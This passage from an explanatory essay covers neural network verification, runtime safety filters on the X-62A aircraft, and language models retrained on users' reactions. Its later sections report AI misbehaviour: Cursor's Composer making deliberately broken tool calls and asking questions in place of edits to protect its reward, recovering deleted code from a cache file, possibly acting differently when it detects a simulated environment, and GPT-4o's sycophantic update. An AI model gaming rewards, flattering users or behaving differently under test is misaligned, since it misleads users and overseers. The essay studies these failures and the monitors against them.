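When a, b and c are all 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. When at least one of them is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. To express "not A", the network uses 1 − a. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses, and the sum can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Nobody has found a method that can, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

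NP-completeness doesn't determine how hard any particular network is to verify. The ACAS Xu networks do not encode difficult puzzles, and Reluplex needed only about 1,200 splits per network to prove the head-on property, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases. NP-completeness also doesn't make verification impossible, because a verifier that tries every case will eventually finish.

As far as anyone knows, no verifier is guaranteed to finish quickly on every network. This matters more for a network that keeps changing than for a frozen one. The makers of a frozen network can wait a week for a proof, but when a network learns in use, a verifier that took two seconds before an update might take hours after it.

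### Verifiers in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three programs solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took one to three seconds on each of the first 40 problems listed.

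The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems in the main part of the competition (3,164 of 3,373). It solved all 18 problems about the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers had built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

Some of the problems concern a whole control system rather than a single answer. In one set, the network being checked includes a model of the system it controls, and the verifier must show that every state counted as safe leads to another safe state. This kind of result was missing for ACAS Xu. Three programs solved all 12 problems in the set, but the systems had only two to six variables.

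The 94% figure is weak evidence about networks in general, because the participants vote on which problems to include. Verifiers did worse on small image networks built as transformers, the design behind large language models. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties of these networks, even though they have fewer than 80,000 weights. Another program, ACT, reported proving all 200 and received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. But ACT received ten penalties for its answers to other problems, so this result warrants some caution.

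Wrong answers are a serious problem for a tool that is supposed to provide certainty. The organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer and took away 150 for an incorrect one, and eight of the 13 programs lost points this way. A newcomer called Agate had 955 penalties, many apparently caused by a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Even α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of problems that its own team had proposed and that contained deliberately hidden counterexamples.

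A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample because it may go unnoticed, whereas anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. Rounding is one possible cause of false proofs. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on accumulated rounding errors increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

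Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it may become less accurate. In one set of image classifiers trained this way, the network with proofs for the most pictures classified 84% of test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. When the researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8 steps, it classified only 57% of the pictures correctly, with proofs for 35%.

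### Proofs about weights that change

A proof applies to the weights the verifier was given. In the two-unit network, both weights in the formula for y were 1. Suppose learning changes the formula to y = h₁ + 1.8h₂. When x is −1, y is now 1.8, so the property the verifier proved no longer holds.

If learning changes the second weight only to 1.2, the property still holds, and incremental verification can show this easily by reusing the old proof. That proof already splits the problem at x = 0, so the verifier only has to recalculate the bounds for the same two cases, and it gets 1 and 1.2.

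In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) built IVAN, a program that works this way. It saves the splits from the first proof, discards those that helped little, and starts the next proof from the rest. To test it, they rounded the weights of several networks to 16 or 8 bits, as engineers often do to make a network run faster. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. In the best case, the time fell from 75.54 seconds to 1.73.

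The advantage depends on the size of the change. When Ugare and colleagues randomly altered every weight by 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as a fresh start. With changes of 10%, it was slower than a fresh start on four of the five networks because the old splits were no longer useful. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes another method of reusing old proofs, which also depends on how much the network has changed.

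Some changes need no new proof at all. Ugare and colleagues worked out how far the weights in the last layer can move before the old proof stops working. For a network with a single output, their formula comes down to

allowed change = margin / largest signal

The margin is the amount by which the property holds, and the largest signal is the greatest combined size of the inputs to the last layer. Each size is the square root of a sum of squares. In the two-unit network, the margin is 0.5 and the largest signal is 1, since h₁ and h₂ are never both above zero. The allowed change is therefore 0.5, so if only the weight on h₂ changes, it can rise to at most 1.5.

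This suggests a way to prove something about a network that is still learning. If designers keep the weights within the allowed range, much as NASA capped the weights in the F-15, a single proof covers every state that learning can reach. But the network can then learn only what fits within that range. The formula also applies only to the last layer, and Ugare and colleagues leave the general case to future work.

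Without such a range, the verifier would have to keep up with the learning. The F-15's networks changed every 0.0125 seconds, so they would have changed 138 times during IVAN's best proof of 1.73 seconds. The Loihi 2 chip would have completed about 5,000 rounds of prediction and learning in that time. The small drone that retrained its control network on the ground took about 9 seconds per round, long enough for current verifiers to prove a few properties of a network the size of ACAS Xu. But the drone's network is larger, and the proofs might not finish in time. An operator that retrains a model every month has plenty of time for a proof and could make it one of the checks before each release. But such models are often far larger than any network in the competition, and it is hard to say what a verifier should prove about them.

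### When nobody can write the specification

The specifications for ACAS Xu are short because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A network that recognises pedestrians in camera images takes the brightness values of pixels as inputs, and nobody can state which combinations of values show a pedestrian. The same person looks different in a raincoat, behind a parked car or at dusk. Engineers use neural networks for this task largely because they cannot write a precise rule that covers every case.

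Verification of image networks therefore usually starts from a picture that a person has labelled. The specification requires the network to give the same answer for all pictures that differ only slightly from this one. Such a proof is useful against small disturbances, but it doesn't cover a picture of a different pedestrian. The differences allowed can also be extremely small. One set of problems in the 2026 competition involves a robot's indoor camera, and the examples that Ladner and colleagues give allow the camera to move by a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a four-thousandth of a degree.

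Another approach uses a second network to define the range of inputs. In one set of problems, a network trained to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits feeds its pictures to a network that reads them. Six programs solved all 72 problems, proving in 64 cases that the digit-reading network is right about every picture the generator can produce within a given range. A similar method could in principle work for pedestrians, but the proof would cover only the pedestrians the generator can produce, and no proof shows that it can produce every pedestrian a car will encounter.

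Language is even harder, because no condition on the words alone can define harmful advice. "Take two tablets" may be good advice for an adult but dangerous for a small child. The competition's safeNLP problems come as close to proofs about language as current verifiers can. One of the two networks is meant to help protect users from harmful medical advice, and the other to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then sorts the lists into two classes.

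To build a specification, the researchers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box in the 30-dimensional space that contained them all. The network has to put every point in the box in the same class as the original sentence. The two best programs solved all 1,080 problems, but the property was true in only 418.

Even those 418 proofs are only loosely related to whether a chatbot will harm a patient, although each fully proves a precise claim. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. Someone can also phrase the same question in a way that falls outside the box. The proofs cover the small network but not the language model that produces its input numbers.

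### Guaranteed safe AI

Dyson denied that anyone could prove an AI to be good, and he is right as long as nobody can specify "good". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, nevertheless argues for demanding proofs of safety from developers. The paper points out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. It concludes that above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety.

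The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how aircraft move when they follow or ignore its advice, and the specification might require them to stay at least 500 feet apart. Unlike the 2017 proofs, a proof of this kind would be about collisions.

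Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. A proof about a model doesn't cover the things the model leaves out, such as the limited speed of the tail surfaces in the later X-15 simulation. An aircraft is also simpler to model than everything a chatbot's advice might lead its users to do. Other obstacles are the size of the networks and the specification, since nobody knows how to write one for harm in general.

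Supporters can reply that a guarantee doesn't have to cover everything to be worthwhile. Engineers already certify aircraft and power stations using incomplete models, and add safety margins for what the models miss. An AI system that controls a power grid has a fairly clear specification, including limits on voltage and frequency. This is a good argument for systems with a narrow task, but it is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, unless developers are willing to restrict the assistant to tasks that somebody can specify.

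Since 2024, the verifier has improved more visibly than the other two parts, though a faster verifier does not help when nobody can write the specification. In 2026 the competition introduced a new standard specification language that can express properties involving several networks at once, so a specification can include a learned model of the surroundings. Vibecheck finished second with no penalties in the main part, which also weakens the objection that formal methods need too much expert labour.

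The objection about size has a partial answer, because we can sometimes check a network's output without proving anything about the network. If a language model writes a computer program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, a small, well-tested proof checker can accept or reject the proof. The check doesn't depend on how many weights the model has or whether they have changed.

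## The X-62A and its safety limits

Checking a network's output can also keep an aircraft safe, without proving anything about the network's weights. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. Machine-learned programs called agents have been flying it since December 2022. Safety pilots on board can switch an agent off. Engineers have also used the aircraft to test an automatic filter that can override unsafe commands from a human pilot or an agent.

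### From the simulator to the cockpit

The first flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2019. In August 2020, agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced fighter pilot in all five of their simulated matches. But according to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained the winning agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

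DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first real flights. Four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) flew different agents against simulated opponents. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. DARPA had planned to try the agents on smaller aircraft first, but skipping that stage saved a year or more. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which was testing its own agents at the time, counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022.

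Published accounts give few details of the training. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team trained an agent for live flight within six months. The agent used a liquid time-constant network, whose units respond faster or slower depending on their input.

According to Chase Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), an official Air Force account, the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. DefenseScoop (2024) dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023. Kohler doesn't say how many of the lines belonged to the agents. He describes engineers changing the software between flights, not software learning in the air, so the X-62A is more like a model that its developers update between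 releases than like NASA's F-15.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finally had the two aircraft fly straight at each other. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI agents, and Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to take over. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory revealed who won. The flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

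This record is encouraging but short. If the pilots had a 13% chance of having to take over on each flight, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of completing 21 flights without a takeover. Because the software kept changing, the 21 flights did not all test the same system. The record also doesn't show that the pilots could have stepped in successfully. At 1,200 miles per hour, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, which leaves little time to notice and correct a mistake.

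### A monitor and a backup

The automatic version of a safety pilot is called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains how it separates safety from everything else a controller has to do. The main controller flies the aircraft as well as it can, and nobody has to verify it. A backup controller performs a simple manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing. A monitor tracks the aircraft and selects which controller flies it. In the Simplex architecture, one form of runtime assurance, the monitor switches completely from the main controller to the backup.

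The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

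A monitor that only checked whether the aircraft had hit anything would always act too late. It has to check whether the backup could still save the aircraft after the main controller's next command. The monitor therefore calculates the state that the command would lead to, simulates the backup from there, and allows the command only if:

- the backup keeps the aircraft within its limits throughout the simulation, and
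- the simulation ends in a state that the backup can keep safe indefinitely, such as level flight in a circle.

Otherwise the monitor rejects the command and switches to the backup. This works as long as the aircraft starts in a state from which the backup can recover it.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car driving towards a wall. Suppose the car is d metres from the wall, is travelling at v metres per second, and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second each second (5 m/s²). Its stopping distance is then v²/10, so the distance it has to spare is

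h = d − v²/10

At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 60 metres away, h is 20 and the car is safe. If the wall is 30 metres away, h is −10. The car has not hit anything yet, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second.

Suppose the car is now 42 metres from the wall, so h is 2, and the monitor checks a command every tenth of a second. A learned controller requests an acceleration of 3 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the car would be 40.0 metres from the wall and travelling at 20.3 m/s, and it would need 41.2 metres to stop. Since h would be −1.2, the monitor rejects the command and brakes. Under full braking, h stays at 2, so the car stops 2 metres from the wall.

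### The control barrier condition

Full braking at the last moment is safe but unpleasant. A control barrier function allows the system to intervene gradually. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, like the spare distance above, and the controller has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The positive number α is chosen by the designer. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. Even if the controller always uses the full allowance, h shrinks only in proportion to its own size:

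h(t) = h(0) · e^(−αt)

This approaches zero but never reaches it.

For the car, let u be its acceleration, with negative values for braking. The distance d falls at a rate of v, and v changes at a rate of u, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/5) · u

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ 5 · (αh/v − 1)

With α = 0.5 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the limits are as follows:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
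|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 100 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 (constant speed) |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the car cannot accelerate at more than 3 m/s², the first limit has no effect. At 60 metres, the filter changes a request to accelerate into half braking but leaves a request to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged. It always picks the allowed command closest to the requested one. At least one command is always allowed, because full braking keeps h constant. A higher α lets the car get closer before the filter intervenes. With α = 1, for example, the car could still hold its speed at 60 metres.

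### Why the guarantee survives learning

The filter's calculations use only the car's distance and speed, the command the learned controller has requested, and the maximum braking, not the controller's weights. If the car is safe now, the filter allows only commands that keep it safe, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. This holds whether the request comes from a carefully tested network, a random number generator, or a network that has changed its weights since the previous request.

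Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't need to repeat the verification when they change the main controller. This is a major advantage over the proofs about ACAS Xu, which applied only to particular weights. It also addresses the concern that a network's behaviour changes faster than people can inspect it, at least for limits that the filter can enforce. This works only if the learning cannot change the filter or the backup.

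The filter guarantees safety, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will do anything useful. If a network always requests full acceleration, the filter will bring the car almost to a standstill in front of the wall, where it will stay. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### The filter in flight

Engineers tried a filter of this kind on the X-62A in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the tests in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They believe it was the first use of a control barrier method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The filter supervised a human pilot, who tried to break its limits in 14 tests over five flights.

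The backup was a level 180-degree turn. Calculating how every command would change h takes too much computing for an aircraft model with eight variables, so the engineers used a simpler rule that blends the two controllers' commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup's command

λ = e^(−βh)

The positive number β sets how early the filter begins to intervene. Far inside the safe region, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. At the edge, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the backup takes over completely.

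The limits included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a maximum of 4 g. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several of them. The aircraft never crossed the boundary or the altitude limits, but it exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than modeled. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently as control passed back and forth. It also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and angle to the airflow to prevent this.

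A hostile human pilot is a good test, because the guarantee is supposed to hold for any commands. But a network can vary its commands faster than a pilot can move the stick, which might expose more differences between the model and the aircraft. The evidence for a learned controller comes from simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft, and a similar filter steered the X-62A away.

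### Flights in 2026

Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* describes an upgrade that prepares the X-62A to test combat systems and cooperation with other aircraft. Stickney's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* reports that an agent trained in simulation practised missile evasion on the X-62A, and dates the milestone to 23 February 2026.

Two test programmes followed in April. In one, called HAVE HEAT, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. This went beyond the earlier dogfights, since *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* had listed real-world sensors among the features the X-62A still lacked. People still flew on these missions, and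 a photo caption in Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* names two who left for one on 16 April.

The other programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to control. It put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. He doesn't explain how the rules work or whether they ever had to override an agent. The next stage will add a radar and a modern data link, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

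### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on how accurate the underlying model is. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². At 20 metres per second it needs 67 metres to stop, but the monitor is still set for 40. If the monitor intervenes only at 40 metres, the car hits the wall at nearly 13 metres per second. Designers can set the monitor for the worst braking they expect, but then it will intervene 27 metres too early on a dry road.

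Pilots may turn off a monitor that intervenes too early. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and judged from test flights that it should wait until a crash was less than 1.5 seconds from becoming unavoidable.

Even with a perfect model, a monitor can fail if its sensors are faulty. If the car's sensor overstates the distance by 10 metres, the monitor brakes 30 metres from the wall when it should have braked at 40. Hobbs and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a faulty navigation system could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its supporting systems and does not act if one has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

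Some situations have no safe fallback. Unlike a car, an aeroplane has to keep moving, and Auto GCAS cannot perform its recovery when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Two limits can also conflict. When an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary, avoiding one may make the other unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may avoid the ground and then cross the boundary.

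Finally, the designers face the problem of writing a specification again, because they have to describe the harm as a region of states that the monitor can measure. They can do this for coming closer than 2,000 feet to another aircraft. But a monitor that measures only positions and speeds can't detect an imminent attack on the wrong aircraft, because an enemy aircraft and an airliner can have the same position and speed.

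### Software that acts through language

A language model that can use other software sometimes meets all these conditions. Suppose it may spend up to $500 on a company's behalf and has spent $460. The spare amount h is $40, so a monitor allows a payment of $30 and blocks one of $60. The model of the situation is subtraction, the sensor is the payment record, and the fallback is to pay nothing. If every payment has to go through the monitor, the limit holds however much the language model changes, though the language model can still spend the $30 on something useless.

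Similar limits can cover files and network connections. Hobbs and colleagues list sandboxing, which restricts what a program can access, as another name for runtime assurance. A monitor could also let a language model delete a file only if there is a copy that the model cannot alter or delete. The aircraft's monitor applies the same condition, allowing a command only if the aircraft can still recover afterward.

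The conditions mostly fail when the harm comes from what the words mean. Nobody has a reliable model of how a reader will respond to advice, and no measured quantity reaches zero when the advice becomes dangerous. The system can often refuse to answer, but that may not be safe for someone who needs urgent help. A monitor cannot recall an email once somebody has read it, so it has to judge the message before it goes out. A second language model could judge the message, but it would be another unverified learned network. If the first model changed and began to write in unfamiliar ways, the second might miss messages it would previously have caught.

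## Models retrained on their users' reactions

Companies that run language models can also have their users judge the output. A programmer who deletes a suggested line of code, or a chatbot user who clicks thumbs-down, provides a judgement that no sensor could. Some companies turn these reactions into a reward, retrain the model on it and release the new version within hours. Their control over the model then depends on how closely the reward matches what they want the model to do.

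In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and announced that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Microsoft took Tay offline after users got it to post racist and abusive messages within a day of its release, in some cases just by telling it to repeat what they wrote.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

A recent and much larger example is Cursor, a program for writing code with language models. (SpaceX bought its maker in August 2026 and renamed the program Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) Cursor's Tab feature predicts the programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion with one key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has a lot of data about which suggestions people accept.

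Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on this data. The model has to learn when to suggest nothing, because wrong suggestions distract people. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, showing the suggestion earns on average

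0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15. At a 10% chance the average is -0.15, so the model does better by suggesting nothing.

The training method is called a policy gradient. The model's behaviour varies at random, and after each action the training procedure adjusts the weights:

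change in weights = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

A negative reward reverses the direction of the weight change. An accepted suggestion has three times the effect of a rejected one, so the effects cancel out when users accept one suggestion in four. The calculation is valid only for actions by the current version of the model, so each time the weights change, Cursor has to release the new version to get data for the next step. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

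The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected far fewer. For example, if users accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 38% of the new model's 79, which is also about 30.

The acceptance rate is an imperfect measure of usefulness. Programmers may readily accept a suggestion that saves them two seconds of typing and hesitate over one that saves ten minutes. GitHub at first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot, a rival product. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub then realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company also began to count how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code.

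In 2022, a programmer who examined Copilot's code found that it used a small formula to filter out unwanted suggestions. The formula had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If its score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. An engineer can read such a formula and quickly change the threshold. Cursor's method instead builds this decision into the model's weights, so engineers have to change the reward and retrain the model to alter it.

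### The five-hour cycle

Composer, another of Cursor's models, carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026 how the company retrains it on its users' reactions as often as every five hours:

1. Users work with the current version of the model.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, including what users do after each edit. The reaction usually comes within an hour.
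3. Software turns the reactions into rewards.
4. The training procedure calculates how to adjust all the weights and produces a new version.
5. The new version goes through a set of automatic tests, including the company's own CursorBench, which look for significant deterioration.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

Most of Composer's training uses simulated tasks, and the company could train on these alone. But although the computer on which a model runs its commands is fairly easy to simulate, the person giving the instructions is much harder.

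At full speed the cycle produces nearly five versions a day. Each version's weights stay fixed until the next version replaces it, although Cursor calls this real-time learning. Composer's engineers can test each new version before anyone uses it, and can keep the old one in case they need to restore it. By contrast, the networks in NASA's F-15 would have changed their weights 1.44 million times in five hours, with no tests in between.

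Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different groups of users different versions of Composer 1.5. By its own figures, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or the margin of error, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figures. The first two measures are presumably close to what the training rewards, so they suggest that the training achieved its target. But an edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed that it is wrong.

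### Why broken tool calls paid

Composer twice learned to raise its reward in ways that did not help users. The first case involved tool calls, the instructions the model uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor's engineers originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

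The rewards can explain the behaviour without the plan that "deliberately" implies. Cursor has not published Composer's rewards, so this explanation assumes they were like the simplified ones for Tab, with 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. Discarding an example has the same effect as a reward of zero, since neither changes the weights.

| Chance of success | Valid call, average reward | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
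|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.35 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 10% | −0.15 | 0 | −0.25 |

On the easier task, a valid call receives more reward than a broken one. On the harder task, a valid call loses 0.15 on average, so a broken call is better. Training can push the model toward broken calls without any reasoning about reward, because each failed attempt makes valid calls on hard tasks slightly less likely and the alternatives, including broken calls, slightly more likely.

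Now suppose that users set 50 easier tasks and 50 harder ones. If Composer always makes valid calls, it completes 30 of the easier tasks and 5 of the harder ones, and its average reward is 0.10. If it makes invalid calls on all the harder tasks, it completes only 30 tasks, but the harder tasks disappear from the data and its average reward rises to 0.35. An engineer who looked only at the reward would think the model had improved a lot.

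Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call now earns −0.25, so a valid call is better whenever it has any chance of success. They don't explain how they discovered the problem. The engineers had chosen Tab's reward of zero for doing nothing, but the same zero in Composer came from a data-cleaning step, which is easy to overlook when checking a reward for mistakes.

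### Questions in place of edits

The other case was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to respond to risky requests with a clarifying question. The engineers could not simply penalise every question, because a good programmer asks questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of a flaw in the reward, the incentive to ask instead of editing never reversed, however rarely the model edited.

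Jackson and colleagues found this by monitoring how often Composer edited code. They changed the reward function to stabilise that rate, which they say would otherwise have fallen precipitously. The monitoring worked because they tracked the editing rate separately from the reward.

They argue that reward hacking is a greater risk when a model trains on live use, because every part of the system that collects and scores reactions may contain a flaw. But they also think the hacking is more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

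That last claim is true but of little use, because both hacks occurred when the reward did not capture what users wanted. The point about users is better, because people notice when a programming assistant stops programming. They complain, but their complaints protect them only from hacks they dislike.

Cursor later showed that engineers can also catch hacks without users. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, its engineers created practice tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and having the model rebuild it. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once decoded a leftover cache file to recover part of the deleted code. In another task, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. The engineers found both hacks with automatic monitoring tools.

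Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, describes another weakness of simulated tests in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says a model can sometimes tell whether its environment is real or simulated, and behaves differently in the two. This is an informal remark and carries less weight than a published experiment, but if it is right, a model could pass the tests before its release and still behave differently with users.

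### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a hack that many users liked. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, a far slower pace than Cursor's. The April 2025 update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

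OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The model's reward already combined several signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

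A simplified example with two signals shows how this can happen:

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of the thumbs signal (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
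| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

When w passes one third, training begins to favour flattery, even though the main signal still rewards honesty more than flattery and nobody has decided that the model should flatter. A company that tested the model at w = 0.25 would see no reversal and might think it safe to raise w a little.

The update passed OpenAI's pre-release tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, even though the company's published specification for its models discouraged it. The automatic evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although they also covered high-stakes questions such as suicide. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it.

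OpenAI has experts talk to each new model before release, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically name sycophancy. The company weighed these impressions against good test results and happy users. It decided to release the update, and later called that decision wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in the model's context. This quickly reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At least some users therefore had the update for about five days.

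Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI promised them a week after the failure, and its account does not show how well they worked.

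OpenAI's mistake was to trust a measure of what users liked as evidence of what was good for them. Wiener's argument from delay explains little about this failure, because OpenAI retrained the model slowly, its own testers noticed something before the release, and nothing forced the company to go ahead that week. Jackson and colleagues' reassurance about unforgiving users also fails here, because the people who might have complained about the flattery were enjoying it. The A/B test made matters worse because it judged the model by users' approval, which the model had learned to win.

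### The argument against freezing

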